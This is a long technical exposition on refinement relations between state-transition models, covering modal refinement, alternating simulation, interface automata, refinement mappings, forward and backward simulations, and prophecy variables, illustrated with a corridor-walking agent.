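We could also define refinement without matching steps, by saying that M thoroughly refines N if every implementation of M is also an implementation of N. Modal refinement implies thorough refinement because modal refinement is transitive: if an implementation I refines M and M refines N, then I refines N. The converse is false, as Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski showed in *On Modal Refinement and Consistency* (2007) with a counterexample they credit to Hüttel.

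Let a again stand for entering the corridor and b for moving right. The counterexample compares two models in which every step except one is optional:

- In S, an optional a leads from s0 to s1, and an optional b leads from s1 to s2, where the model stops.
- In T, one optional a leads from t0 to t1, where a must step b leads to t2. Another optional a leads from t0 to t3. The model stops in t2 and t3.

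S does not modally refine T:

1. The may step from s0 to s1 needs a match in T, which can only lead to t1 or t3.
2. s1 cannot be paired with t1, because T requires b in t1 and S only permits it in s1.
3. s1 cannot be paired with t3, because S permits b in s1 and T forbids it in t3.

Yet every implementation of S is an implementation of T. An implementation of S can have several ways to enter, or none. After each entry, we pair the agent's state with t1 if the agent can move right and with t3 if it cannot. T also modally refines S, with both t1 and t3 paired with s1. The two models therefore have the same implementations.

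S leaves open whether the motor works, while T lists the two cases separately. Modal refinement requires a single partner for s1, so it does not allow a different partner for each case. For the same reason, S does not settle whether the formula "b is possible or impossible" holds after every a, whereas T guarantees that it does.

This error is safe for an agent changing models, because a successful check always means that the new model introduces no new implementations. A failed check may be a false alarm, but not if the new model is itself an implementation, as C5 and D5 are. Such a model is one of its own implementations, so if all its implementations are also implementations of the old model, it modally refines the old model.

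There are also no false alarms if the looser model N is deterministic, meaning that each of its states has at most one may step under each action. We can show this by pairing s with t whenever every implementation of s also implements t. Suppose M has a may step under a from s to s′. For any implementation of s′, some implementation of s has an a-step leading to it. That implementation of s also implements t, so t has a may step under a, which leads to a unique t′ because N is deterministic. Every implementation of s′ therefore implements t′, so (s′, t′) is also a pair.

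Now suppose N has a must step under a from t to t′. Every implementation of s then has an a-step. If s had no must step under a, an implementation could omit every a-step, so s has one. By the first part, this step leads to a state paired with t′. The pairs therefore meet both conditions of modal refinement.

C3 is not deterministic, so this result does not cover partial models that we compare with it. For such cases, *On Refinements of Boolean and Parametric Modal Transition Systems* (2013) suggests using a "deterministic hull", the tightest deterministic model that allows everything N allows. If M refines N, containment holds, and if M does not refine the hull of N, containment fails. The exact test is needed only when M refines the hull but not N.

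Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski proved that the exact test is co-NP-hard and conjectured that it was PSPACE-complete. Beneš and colleagues then showed that it is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can decide it in polynomial time on all inputs. The test takes polynomial time if the looser model is deterministic or has a fixed size.

The counterexample contradicts the title of Huth's 2005 paper. The paper's main theorem is that modal refinement coincides with containment for all modal transition systems whose states have finitely many successors. S and T meet this condition, so the theorem is false as stated.

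The mistake is in how the proof combines two strategies for the matching game. For S and T, these strategies come from two versions of S that both refine T, one in which b is required and one in which b is removed. The defender answers a by moving to t1 in the first version and to t3 in the second. For S itself, the proof has the defender follow the second strategy until the attacker plays b, and then switch to the first. But by then the defender is in t3, where b is impossible.

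Antonik and colleagues, including Huth, call completeness "known to be false" and trace counterexamples to Hüttel's 1988 master's thesis. Huth's result for simpler models still stands. If a model is only a list of facts, each true, false or open, one model refines another exactly when every implementation of the first is also an implementation of the second.

Researchers have not yet found a replacement for modal refinement that is both exact and efficient to compute. Basile (2023), in *Non-reducible Modal Transition Systems*, observes that in all the published counterexamples, the looser model has a nondeterministic choice that the other model removes. He attributes the counterexamples to an ambiguity in what two steps with the same label mean. Either the designer has not decided where the action leads, as in C3, or the outcome is really open, as in a coin toss. Modal refinement treats both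 cases alike, so a refinement may remove one outcome of the toss. Basile's relation requires a refinement to keep or remove such steps together, but he shows that it is not transitive and sometimes accepts a model with implementations that the looser model lacks.

### Why implementations are compared by equivalence

Modal refinement is a one-way relation between partial models, but between implementations it is bisimulation, which is symmetric. Fahrenberg and Legay prove that no similar theory can exist in which implementations are also ordered one way, for instance by simulation.

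They start from the requirement that a theory of partial models should provide, for each implementation I, a description that I meets and that other implementations meet only if they meet exactly the same descriptions as I. In modal transition systems, this description is I itself with every step marked as a must. Suppose that J meets every description that I meets. Then J meets this description of I, so I and J meet exactly the same descriptions. The relation "J meets every description that I meets" is therefore symmetric.

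Equivalences cause no such problem. Fahrenberg and Legay construct theories, based on disjunctive modal transition systems, for most of the known equivalences between trace equivalence and bisimilarity, including mutual ready simulation and the nested simulations. A designer can therefore choose how finely to distinguish finished models. But to let a new model differ from the old one in only one direction, the designer has to make the old model partial and mark which of its steps are open.

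## Alternating simulation: when an agent and its environment both choose

In C3, the agent chooses to move left or right, but it does not choose whether a move from the middle reaches an end. Plain simulation does not distinguish between the two, so a refinement may drop some of the agent's options or some of an action's possible outcomes. Losing an option can hurt the agent, while losing a possible outcome only makes the action more predictable.

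C5 and D5 both refine C3. In C5, every move has a single outcome, so the agent gains a guaranteed way to reach the right end. D5 also removes the option to move right from cell 3, so the agent cannot get from the left end to the right end.

So far we have asked whether all behaviours meet a goal, or whether some behaviour does. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, also ask whether one party can make choices that ensure the goal is met whatever the others do. Their example is a computer in which several processors share a memory. "Processor *a* can always eventually read" is true in the ordinary sense even if *a* needs the others to cooperate. A designer usually wants *a* to be able to read no matter how the others behave.

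### The definition, one choice at a time

*Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath, 2012) describes a two-player transition system by its labelled states, the moves each player has in each state, and the state that results from each pair of moves. Here the players are the agent and its environment, and we call the environment's move a reply. In C3, the reply to a move right from "middle" decides whether the agent stays in the middle or arrives at the right end. The outcome depends on the agent's cell, which C3 leaves out, so no real opponent is needed. Treating the missing detail as an opponent means planning for the worst case.

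An alternating simulation of the old model by the new one is a relation R between new states s and old states t. Every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

1. s and t have the same state label.
2. For every agent move in t, there is an agent move in s such that, for every reply to it in s, there is a reply in t that leads to a matching state. The two states reached are then again a pair in R.

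Each initial state of the new model must also be related to an initial state of the old one, as in the version that *A Simpler Alternative* (2022) uses.

Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019), in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, explain the second condition as a game with four moves in each round. In the terms of the earlier matching game:

1. The attacker picks an agent move in the old model. It may be any move, because a strategy for the old model might use any of them.
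2. The defender picks an agent move in the new model. One suitable replacement is enough.
3. The attacker picks a reply in the new model. It may be any reply, because the agent doesn't control it.
4. The defender picks a reply in the old model. One is enough, because it shows that the old model already allowed for this outcome.

The defender must choose a move before seeing the environment's reply, and this order matters. Suppose the agent could always enter a room in the old model, but in the new model the room has two doors, and the environment locks one after the agent has chosen which to try. The new model fails the check because the environment can lock whichever door the defender picks. If the defender could see the reply first, the new model would pass, even though the agent can no longer be sure of getting in.

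Alternating simulation applies one direction of plain simulation to the agent's moves and the other to the environment's replies. Each direction is a special case, if we ignore the names of actions. When the environment never has more than one reply, the new model must match every agent move of the old one, which preserves "success is possible". When the agent never has more than one move, the old model must match every reply of the new one, which preserves "success is certain".

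### The corridor as a game

Let C3 be the old model and C5 the new one, and pair each cell with its sensor reading, as before. The agent answers each move in C3 with the same move in C5. From cell 3, a move right has one reply, which leads to cell 4, and C3 has the matching reply "middle". From cell 4, a move right leads to cell 5, and C3 has the matching reply "right end". The other moves work the same way, so C5 passes.

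The agent keeps every ability in C5 that it has in C3, and gains another. Starting from the left end, it can avoid the right end in both by always moving left. In C5 it can also be sure of reaching the right end by moving right four times, whereas in C3 the environment may keep it in the middle forever.

The check fails in the other direction, with C5 as the old model and C3 as the new one. To match a move right from cell 3, there must be a move from "middle" that always leads to a middle state, but either move from "middle" may lead to an end. An agent that switches from C5 to C3 can therefore no longer be sure of reaching the right end, even though the corridor has not changed.

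The verdict on D5 depends on whether the agent may answer a move with a different one. Chatterjee and colleagues allow this, so D5 passes against C3, because in cell 3 the agent can answer "right" with "left", which leads to cell 2, another middle cell. C3 doesn't guarantee that a move right from the middle will get anywhere, so D5 violates no guarantee about where the agent can end up.

If the agent must answer with the same move, D5 fails, as it did under ready simulation, because the agent cannot move right from cell 3. A designer should require the same moves if the goal mentions actions or if the agent will execute its old plans literally. If the old model is C5 instead of C3, D5 fails under either rule, because C5, unlike C3, guarantees a way to the right end.

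The deletion procedure for plain simulation also works here, with condition 2 as the test for each pair. In *Alternating refinement relations* (1998), Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi introduced the relation for systems with many components. They asked whether a new system refines a chosen set A of components without constraining the rest. The components in A together act as the agent, and the others act as the environment. The check takes polynomial time, and Chatterjee and colleagues later reduced the bound from (n·m)² to m², where n is the number of states and m is the size of the transition relation.

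The 1998 paper also studied alternating trace containment, which compares only traces. For every strategy in the old model, some strategy in the new model must produce only traces that the old strategy could produce. Deciding whether this holds is EXPTIME-complete. As with plain simulation, matching states step by step is a stricter requirement that is easier to check.

### Carrying a winning strategy across

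Control engineers use alternating simulation to plan in a small "abstract" model and act in a large "concrete" one. For an agent that has just adopted a more detailed model, the abstract model is the old one and the concrete model is the new one. Calbert, Girard and Jungers restate the central theorem in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024): if the relation holds, then for every strategy in the old model, there is a strategy in the new model that produces only runs matching those of the old strategy.

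The agent can construct the new strategy as it acts. It stores a partner t of its current state s and repeats four steps:

1. Look up the move that the old strategy prescribes in t.
2. Make the answering move in s, which condition 2 provides.
3. Observe the new state s′.
4. Among the old model's replies to the prescribed move, find one that leads to a partner t′ of s′, and store t′.

Step 4 always succeeds because condition 2 covers every reply. The stored states form a run that could have occurred in the old model under the old strategy, and their labels match the labels of the agent's actual run. So if the old strategy always achieves a goal about labels, the new strategy does too. The same argument holds for goals with no time limit, such as visiting both ends of a corridor again and again.

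That goal shows why the agent has to store t. Suppose a corridor has three cells, and the old model splits the middle cell into "middle, arrived from the left" and "middle, arrived from the right". The old strategy moves right in the first state and left in the second, so the agent paces from end to end. In the new model the middle is a single cell, with both of those states as partners. A strategy that looks only at the current cell would always make the same move there, so the agent would keep returning to the same end. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) uses a similar example to show that a memoryless strategy may need memory once it is carried over.

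The bookkeeping can take a lot of memory. The agent needs the old model's replies to carry out step 4, so it can't simply discard that model after the change, and its new strategy may contain the whole of it. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) notes that such models typically have millions of states and transitions.

It also has to know its exact state in the new model. Suppose the old model has a move "leave" from the middle, and in the new model the exit lies to the left of cell 2 and to the right of cell 4. The correct response to "leave" then depends on which cell it is in, and a sensor that reads only "middle" does not reveal that.

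Reissig and colleagues avoid both problems with a stricter relation, which they call a feedback refinement relation. The agent must answer with the same move, and every partner of the new state it reaches must be a possible outcome in the old model. The agent can then look up any partner of its current state and do what the old strategy prescribes there. Conversely, they prove that if every old strategy works when connected to the new model this way, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation. C5 and C3 meet the stricter conditions, so an agent in C5 can follow any C3 strategy by reading its sensor.

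The drawback of this simplicity is that the agent can't tailor its move to the cell, which it must do to find the exit. Calbert and colleagues describe several relations in between, each requiring the agent to store or observe something different. They also show that if each new state has only one partner, alternating simulation is enough for the agent to work without memory. *Approximate* versions, such as the one in *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026), let paired states differ slightly.

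### Which abilities survive

In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩φ means that the agent has a strategy that makes φ true on every resulting path. The quantifier ∃ of the earlier logics corresponds to a strategy that all the players follow together, and ∀ corresponds to φ being true whatever the players do. A more general version, ATL*, combines these strategy operators with temporal operators as freely as CTL* does with its path quantifiers.

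Alternating simulation preserves the formulas that use only ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ and put "not" only in front of state labels. To prove the one-step case, suppose the agent can force φ from t. Then the agent has a move at t after which every reply leads to a state where φ is true. At t's partner s, the agent has a matching move, and every reply to it leads to a partner of one of those states. By induction, φ is true there as well.

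These formulas can nest one ability inside another. For example, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F success means that the agent can act so that it always remains able to force success. Plain simulation does not preserve the similar goal "success always remains possible" in either direction. Alur and colleagues point out that abilities, unlike possibilities, also continue to hold when a designer places a component in a larger system.

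For a utility that depends only on the labels along a path, the same argument gives

guaranteed(old) ≤ guaranteed(new),

where "guaranteed" is the best value that the agent can ensure against every reply. In the earlier trolley example, the arrival time that the agent can guarantee improves from six moves by trolley in C3 to four on foot in C5, but only if it plans again, because a strategy carried over from C3 still takes the trolley.

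Alternating simulation gives no such protection to possibilities that the agent could not enforce. As under ready simulation, the corridor with the sticky middle cell passes against C3, even if the agent must answer with the same moves.

### Adding and removing actions

Every ready simulation of the new model by the old is also an alternating simulation of the old by the new. Paired states have the same available actions, so the agent can answer each action in the old model with the same action in the new one, and the old model can match every outcome that follows. The converse is false because alternating simulation lets the new model add actions for the agent. The table compares the relations when the agent must answer with the same action.

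| Change in the new model | Plain simulation by the old model | Ready simulation by the old model | Alternating simulation of the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes an action | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Adds an action | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Removes one of several outcomes | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Adds an outcome with no match in the old model | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

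So the agent that discovers a hatch in cell 3 of C5 can add "climb" to its model and keep all its old abilities, as long as it never starts in the loft. The loft needs no partner in C5 because the strategies carried over from C5 never lead there.

This freedom weakens safety goals. In C5, "never enter the loft" is true whatever the agent does. In the new model, the agent can ensure this but may not if it has another reason to climb. A designer also cannot use the relation to remove a harmful option. If the old model had a move that was sure to break a window, the new model needs one too, because breaking the window was one of the agent's abilities.

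### Interface automata

Software engineers apply the same idea to components that exchange messages. De Alfaro and Henzinger's interface automata distinguish a component's inputs, which its environment sends, from its outputs, which the component sends. A component may wait for an input but never waits to send an output, so an error occurs if the receiver is not ready to accept it.

In *A linear-time branching-time perspective on interface automata*, Vogler and Lüttgen (2020) describe a client that sends a message and waits for "ok". A second component transmits the message and waits for the network to respond. It sends "ok" after a positive acknowledgement, but after a negative one it resets the lower layer and sends "retry", which the client never accepts. Once the negative acknowledgement has arrived, nothing outside the two components can prevent the error. The combined model therefore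 omits the negative acknowledgement as an input, which means the network must not send it at that point. The components would be incompatible if no environment could prevent an error.

Under alternating simulation, a new component refines an old one if it accepts every input that the old one accepted and sends only outputs that the old one might have sent. The user chooses the inputs and the component replies with outputs, so refinement preserves the user's abilities. Anyone who could use the old component without errors can also use the new one. Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski showed in *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories* that interface automata correspond to a subset of modal transition systems, in which inputs are essentially required steps and outputs are optional ones. On this subset, alternating simulation coincides with modal refinement.

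De Alfaro and Henzinger's definition of alternating simulation assumes that each input leads to only one state. Vogler and Lüttgen show that the definition fails without this assumption. Suppose a new component can respond to an input in two ways, and one of them leads to an output that the user can't accept. The defender can pick the harmless response, so the component passes even though the user can't control which response occurs. Vogler and Lüttgen's corrected relation requires the old component to match every response the new one can make to an input that the old one accepts, as the third choice in our game requires.

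They nevertheless recommend a coarser relation, which de Alfaro and Henzinger had proposed four years earlier. Under this relation, a new component has to accept only the old component's guaranteed inputs, which are those the old component would accept whatever internal steps it had taken. Suppose a component accepts "print" now but may silently switch to a state where it does not. A careful user would never send "print", so a replacement loses nothing by refusing it. Alternating simulation would still require the replacement to accept it.

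The original theory had a flaw that may explain why its inventors abandoned this relation. Whether three components were compatible could depend on which two an engineer combined first. Vogler and Lüttgen trace the flaw to the way the theory removed dangerous inputs. When a component could respond to a negative acknowledgement in two ways, the theory removed only the response that led to an error, although the network could not control which response occurred. Removing the input altogether fixes the problem and makes both the stricter relation and the limit of one response per input unnecessary.

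Janssen and colleagues argue for a coarser relation because alternating simulation can distinguish components that no realistic external test could tell apart. Their alternative compares the traces a user can observe, including refused inputs. After any trace that the old component fully specifies, the new one may produce only outputs that the old one could produce, and may refuse only inputs that the old one could refuse. The two relations are the same for deterministic models. The objection matters to an agent that can only experiment on a system, but it matters less to one that has both models and can compare their states directly.

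Both the coarse and the strict relations for interface automata allow a new component to omit any output. A transport component that accepts every message and never sends "ok" causes no errors but leaves the client waiting forever. Vogler and Lüttgen call this unsatisfactory in practice and propose a ready simulation for interface automata, in which paired states must offer the same outputs. Total silence does not occur in the two-player systems above because every move has at least one reply.

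### Preserving what the agent cannot force

Alternating simulation preserves the abilities of only one player. Suppose a caretaker can switch the agent off at any time, and the model counts the caretaker as part of the environment. A new model in which the switch no longer works can still pass the check, because the check allows the environment to lose replies. To preserve the caretaker's ability, a designer could run the check again with the caretaker as the protected player, or use a relation that protects both players.

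De Alfaro and colleagues define such a relation for games in which the players take turns. Both players have must moves and may moves, as in a modal transition system. A must move leads to a set of states, and the player who makes it doesn't control which of them results. In a refinement:

- every may move has a match among the may moves of the old model;
- for every must move of the old model, the new model has a must move each of whose outcomes matches one of the old outcomes.

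Both rules apply to both players. So if either player has a strategy that uses only must moves and wins against all the opponent's may moves, that strategy also wins in every refinement.

For each goal about the course of the game, exactly one of three things is true: the agent can force the goal in every refinement, the opponent can prevent it in every refinement, or the old model leaves the matter open. Here are three goals for an agent at the left end of C3, if we read a move right from "middle" as a must move to the set of "middle" and "right end", and treat the move left in the same way:

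| Can the agent force this? | Verdict in C3 | In C5 | In D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stand at the right end | yes | yes | yes |
| Stand at the right end after one move | no | no | no |
| Eventually stand at the right end | open | yes | no |

D5 counts as a refinement because moves have no names in this version. Under ordinary alternating simulation, the "no" in the second row would not be guaranteed to hold in a refinement, because a new model could add a jump from the left end to the right end and still count as one. De Alfaro and colleagues' relation excludes the jump because C3 has no may move that matches it.

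For games with finitely many outcomes at each step, they prove that the relation preserves every definite verdict in a logic that can nest statements about both players' abilities to any depth, and that no weaker relation does. They also show how to build the old model from the new one so that it settles as many goals as any model with the same states could. Checking the relation still takes polynomial time. But the agent can no longer add "climb" to its model unless the old model already included a matching step as a possibility, so a designer who wants to rule out new abilities has to decide in advance which discoveries to allow.

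## Proving refinement: mappings, forward and backward simulations, and prophecy variables

The deletion procedure starts from a list of pairs of states, so it can't handle a model with infinitely many states, such as one that stores every input an agent has received. To show that a looser model allows everything such a model does, we have to write a proof. Software engineers write these proofs to show that a program meets its specification, and they usually prove only that the looser model N has all the traces of the detailed model M. As we saw, this trace inclusion is enough to carry over any goal with a single ∀ at the front.

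A direct proof would take an arbitrary, possibly infinite path of M and construct a matching path of N. The methods below replace most of this work with checks on single states and steps.

### Refinement mappings

The simplest method uses a function f from the states of M to the states of N. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, call f a refinement mapping if it meets four conditions:

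1. s and f(s) have the same state label.
2. f sends initial states of M to initial states of N.
3. For every step of M from s to s′, either N has a step from f(s) to f(s′) or f(s) = f(s′).
4. If N has a further requirement on whole paths, such as a fairness assumption, f sends every path that M allows to a path that meets it.

If steps have action labels, the two steps in condition 3 must also have the same action, and only internal steps of M may leave f(s) unchanged. The map from the cells of C5 to the sensor readings of C3 is a refinement mapping.

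Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, work through an example with unlimited states. A machine receives integers one at a time and, after each one, outputs the average of all the integers so far. The visible variable "in" holds the input that is waiting, or the word "ready" if there is none, and "out" holds the latest output. Two models describe this machine. The sequence model stores the list of all inputs, seq. The totals model stores only the number of outputs so far, num, and the sum of the inputs that went into them, sum. Here is a run with the inputs 3 and −2:

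| Event | in | out | seq | num | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | ready | 0 | ⟨ ⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| input 3 | 3 | 0 | ⟨3⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| output 3 | ready | 3 | ⟨3⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| input −2 | −2 | 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| output ½ | ready | ½ | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 2 | 1 |

The mapping from the sequence model to the totals model computes num and sum from seq. When the machine is ready, num is the length of seq and sum is the total of its entries. When an input is waiting, the mapping leaves out the last entry, because the totals model does not count an input until the next output.

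We can now check the two kinds of step. An input step adds an entry to seq, but the mapping does not count that entry, so num and sum stay the same, as they do in the totals model. An output step leaves seq alone and makes the machine ready, so the mapping now counts the last entry. This raises num by 1 and sum by the last entry. The totals model raises sum by the waiting input, so the two agree if the last entry is the waiting input.

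That is true in every state the machine can reach, but not in every combination of values for the variables. The proof therefore needs an invariant, a statement that is true in every initial state and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that whenever an input is waiting, seq ends with it. (Lamport and Merz's version also requires "out" to be an integer, which the output ½ contradicts, but the proof does not use that part.)

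### History variables

The two models have the same visible behaviour, so the totals model also refines the sequence model, but no refinement mapping can prove it. The inputs 3 and −2 leave the totals model with num = 2, sum = 1 and out = ½, and so do the inputs 0 and 1. The mapping would have to send this one state to both a sequence that ends in −2 and one that ends in 1.

The totals model discards information that the mapping needs. Lamport and Merz restore it with a history variable h, which starts as the empty sequence, gains each input as it arrives, and does not change at an output. Setting seq equal to h then gives a refinement mapping. Adding h is harmless because it only records what happens, so the enlarged model can still take every step the original could, from any state and with any value of h.

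We can also avoid the extra variable by using a relation, which can pair one state with several others. We pair the state with num = 2 and sum = 1 with every sequence of two integers that add up to 1, and treat the other states the same way. This relation is an ordinary simulation. Lynch and Vaandrager (1994), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, call it a forward simulation because it matches each step from the earlier state to the later one. Their definition also allows internal steps, as weak simulation does. They prove that a forward simulation from M to N exists exactly when we can add a history variable to M and then find a refinement mapping to N.

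### Matching steps backwards

Trace inclusion does not guarantee a forward simulation. Let M be a(b+c) and let N be ab + ac, where a again stands for entering the corridor, b for moving right and c for going back out. The two models have the same traces, but N has two a-transitions, and the one taken determines whether b or c is available next.

As before, M goes from v0 to v1, and from there b leads to v2 and c leads to v3. In N, w0 leads to both w1 and w3, then b leads from w1 to w2 and c leads from w3 to w4. A forward simulation from M to N would have to relate v1 to w1 or w3. But w1 can't match c and w3 can't match b, so no such simulation exists.

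A backward simulation matches steps from the later state to the earlier one. It is a relation between the states of M and N that meets these conditions:

1. Every state of M has at least one partner, and partners have the same state label.
2. Every partner of an initial state of M is an initial state of N.
3. For every step of M from s to s′ under an action a, and for every partner t′ of s′, some partner t of s has a step to t′ under a.

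For a(b+c) and ab + ac, the relation is {(v0, w0), (v1, w1), (v1, w3), (v2, w2), (v3, w4)}. It passes the check for each step of M:

- After the step a to v1, the partner may be w1 or w3, and w0 has an a-step to each.
- After the step b to v2, the partner is w2, and w1 has a b-step to it.
- After the step c to v3, the partner is w4, and w3 has a c-step to it.

The pair (v1, w3) would fail a forward check because v1 can do b and w3 cannot. A backward check only requires w3 to have a possible past.

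This proves trace inclusion because, for any finite path of M, we can build a matching path of N backward from its last state. We choose a partner for the last state of M's path. Condition 3 then gives a partner for the state before it, with a matching step between the two partners. We repeat this until we reach the start of the path, where condition 2 guarantees that the partner is an initial state of N.

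The method can fail for infinite paths, because they have no last state to begin from. Suppose that in M the agent moves right forever along an endless track. In N, its battery starts with enough charge for some finite number of moves, however large, and the agent stops when the charge runs out. If we pair every state of M with every state of N, the three conditions are met, because a battery with charge for n moves could have had charge for n + 1 moves one step earlier. Every finite trace of M is a trace of N. But the agent always stops in N and never stops in M, so the goal "eventually stop" holds in N but not in M.

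Lynch and Vaandrager exclude such cases by requiring each state of M to have only finitely many partners. The paths that match finite prefixes of the infinite path then form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point. By König's lemma, this tree contains an infinite path, which is the match we need.

A backward simulation from M to N establishes trace inclusion but not M ≼ N, so it may not preserve universal goals with one ∀ inside another. For example, there is a backward simulation from a(b + c) to ab + ac, but the property "after every a, either every next move is b or every next move is c" is true in ab + ac and false in a(b + c).

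### Combining the two directions

Lynch and Vaandrager show that if every trace of M is also a trace of N, a forward simulation from M to N exists whenever N is deterministic. Under the same condition, a backward simulation exists whenever M is a forest, meaning that exactly one path leads to each of its states. In our example, a(b+c) is a forest, so a backward simulation to ab + ac must exist, but a forward simulation is not guaranteed because ab + ac is not deterministic.

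In the general case we can use an intermediate model whose states are the finite traces of M and whose steps each add one action to the trace. This model is deterministic, so there is a forward simulation from M to it. It is also a forest, so there is a backward simulation from it to N. The two methods together can therefore prove any true inclusion between sets of finite traces. The same holds for infinite traces if N can be in only finitely many states after each finite trace.

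A single relation, called a forward-backward simulation, can also replace both. It pairs each state of M with *sets* of states of N. In the example, v1 would be paired with {w1, w3}. The relation is checked forward from set to set, and backward only within a step, where each member of the later set must be reachable from some member of the earlier one.

### Prophecy variables

A history variable turns a forward simulation into a refinement mapping, and a prophecy variable, which records a guess about the future, does the same for a backward simulation. In a note on his paper with Abadi, Lamport recalls that Jim Saxe found a simple example where history variables were not enough and proposed a more complicated kind of mapping to deal with it. Lamport realised that ordinary mappings would do if a variable could predict the future.

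Lamport and Merz's simplest version guesses which step of a certain kind will come next. To add such a variable p to a model:

1. Let p start with any of the possible guesses as its value.
2. Allow a step of the kind in question only if p predicts it, and let p take any value afterwards, as the next guess.
3. Let all other steps leave p unchanged.

In a(b+c), let p predict whether b or c will come next. The state v1 then splits into (v1, b), where the agent can only move right, and (v1, c), where it can only go back out. The refinement mapping to ab + ac sends (v1, b) to w1 and (v1, c) to w3. It sends v0 to w0, v2 to w2 and v3 to w4, whatever the value of p. Every step of the enlarged model maps to a step of ab + ac.

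The enlarged model has the same traces as a(b+c). Every path of a(b+c) has a matching path in the enlarged model on which all the guesses are right, and a wrong guess can only leave the enlarged model stuck. Getting stuck adds no trace if the original model is allowed to stop at that point. If a further requirement forces the model to go on, that requirement excludes the path with the wrong guess. Lamport and Merz agree that a model with such guesses is "weird", but nobody is going to build it because it is only a step in the proof.

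Their first example is a version of the averaging machine that hides its inputs and may discard an input instead of averaging it. An observer sees only the outputs, which could all have come from the totals model. But a mapping has to specify, as soon as an input arrives, whether the totals model has received it too. The totals model can't discard an input it has received, and it can't produce the next output in one step if it hasn't received the input. A prophecy variable p that predicts "output" or "discard" solves the problem, because the mapping can map the machine to a state that is still ready whenever p predicts a discard.

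This example doesn't need prophecy variables. If we add an idle step before each output, the totals model can receive the input during that step, when the machine is about to use it. Lamport and Merz point out that this works only because the machine hides its inputs.

Prophecy is harder to avoid in their more realistic example. Several writers each have a register, and a reader must return the values that all the registers held at one instant. It can read only one register at a time, so it makes repeated passes until two passes in a row agree, then returns those values. Each write also has a number, so a register never returns to an earlier value. In the looser model, each write and each read of all the registers happens at a single instant.

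Suppose the reader has finished one pass and has begun the second by reading writer w's register, which has not changed. Then w writes a new value. What happens next determines whether the read comes before or after this write in the looser model:

- If nobody else writes, the second pass agrees with the first. The reader returns w's old value, so the read came before the write.
- If another writer changes a register that the reader has not yet reached, the passes disagree. If there are no further writes, the reader makes two more passes and returns w's new value, so the read came after the write.

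At the moment when w writes, nothing in the detailed model determines which of these is the case.

### When a mapping is sure to exist

A mapping can also fail to exist because N takes more steps than M, since condition 3 allows extra steps only in M. For example, there is no mapping from C4 to the earlier corridor with a warm-up step before each move if we hide the warm-up. Abadi and Lamport allow prophecy variables to add idle steps to M, while Lamport and Merz use a separate "stuttering variable" that counts them down.

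Abadi and Lamport's main theorem is that these additions are enough under three conditions. If every visible behaviour of M is also a visible behaviour of N, we can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to M so that a refinement mapping to N exists, provided that:

- M is *machine closed*. Any further requirement on M's whole paths, such as fairness, must not rule out any finite path that M's steps allow.
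- N has *finite invisible nondeterminism*. After any finite part of a visible behaviour, there are only finitely many possibilities for what N has done out of sight.
- N is *internally continuous*. If N forbids a complete path, we can tell this from the visible part of the path together with some finite portion of the whole.

Without the first condition, M's steps could allow everything, and only the requirement on whole paths would exclude what N forbids. The variables are added to M's steps, so they could not then make those steps match N's.

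Abadi and Lamport illustrate the other two conditions with counters, but we can use the corridor. Suppose the agent starts at the left end and always moves right. Let M be C3 with the fairness assumption that the agent eventually reaches the right end. Let N choose any finite number of inner cells at the start, keep it hidden, and then behave like a corridor of that length. M and N have the same traces. A mapping from M to N would depend on the length from the start, so a prophecy variable would have to predict it from infinitely many possible values. Abadi and Lamport allow only finitely many predictions in each state, because an infinite choice can change a model's behaviour. In C3 without the fairness assumption, for example, predicting a finite length would exclude the path on which the agent stays in the middle forever.

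To see why internal continuity is needed, let M be C3 without the fairness assumption. Let N be C3 with a hidden note, fixed at the start, that records whether the agent will ever reach the right end. N forbids a path on which the note is "yes" and the agent stays in the middle forever. But N allows the readings on that path, since the note could have been "no", and it allows every finite part of the path, since the agent might still arrive. Only the whole path violates N, and no refinement mapping from M to N exists even with history and prophecy variables.

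If N describes only what must never happen, it always meets the third condition and can be written so that it also meets the second. A designer who writes the models suitably can therefore count on a mapping for goals such as "never enter a bad state", but has no such guarantee for goals with "eventually".

Abadi and Lamport could drop the last two conditions by requiring directly that the prophecy variable leave M's visible behaviour unchanged. They saw little practical value in this, because proving that the behaviour is unchanged is the same kind of problem as proving that M refines N.

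Lamport and Merz avoid the unlimited guess another way, with a "prophecy constant", a value that stays fixed for the whole proof. Each path of the fair C3 reaches the right end after some number of moves, n. They would make n the constant and consider only the paths with that n. A history variable x counts the moves so far, and the mapping sends the state after x moves to cell x + 1 of a corridor with n + 1 cells, until the agent reaches the right end and stays there. Since this works for every n, it covers all the paths.

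With prophecy constants, history variables and stuttering variables, a mapping exists whenever M refines N, provided the language of the proof is expressive enough. The three conditions are not needed. Lamport and Merz credit the idea to Wim Hesselink. In the proof, the constant predicts M's entire path, a history variable counts how far M has gone along it, and the mapping looks up the corresponding state on a matching path of N. Lamport and Merz concede that this "defeats the purpose" of refinement mappings, since the constant still involves the hard reasoning about whole paths. The theorem shows that a mapping exists, but someone still has to find one that is simpler than a direct proof. Lamport and Merz write that they never managed to define the original prophecy variables for a realistic example.

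### Prophecies as commitments in a game

In the matching game, a prophecy lets the defender use information about the attacker's future moves. Without it, when the attacker plays a in a(b+c), the defender has to choose between w1 and w3, and the attacker then plays the move that the defender can't match. Trace inclusion would let the defender see the attacker's whole path before choosing. The game is sound because a win for the defender proves inclusion, but it is incomplete because the defender may lose even when inclusion holds.

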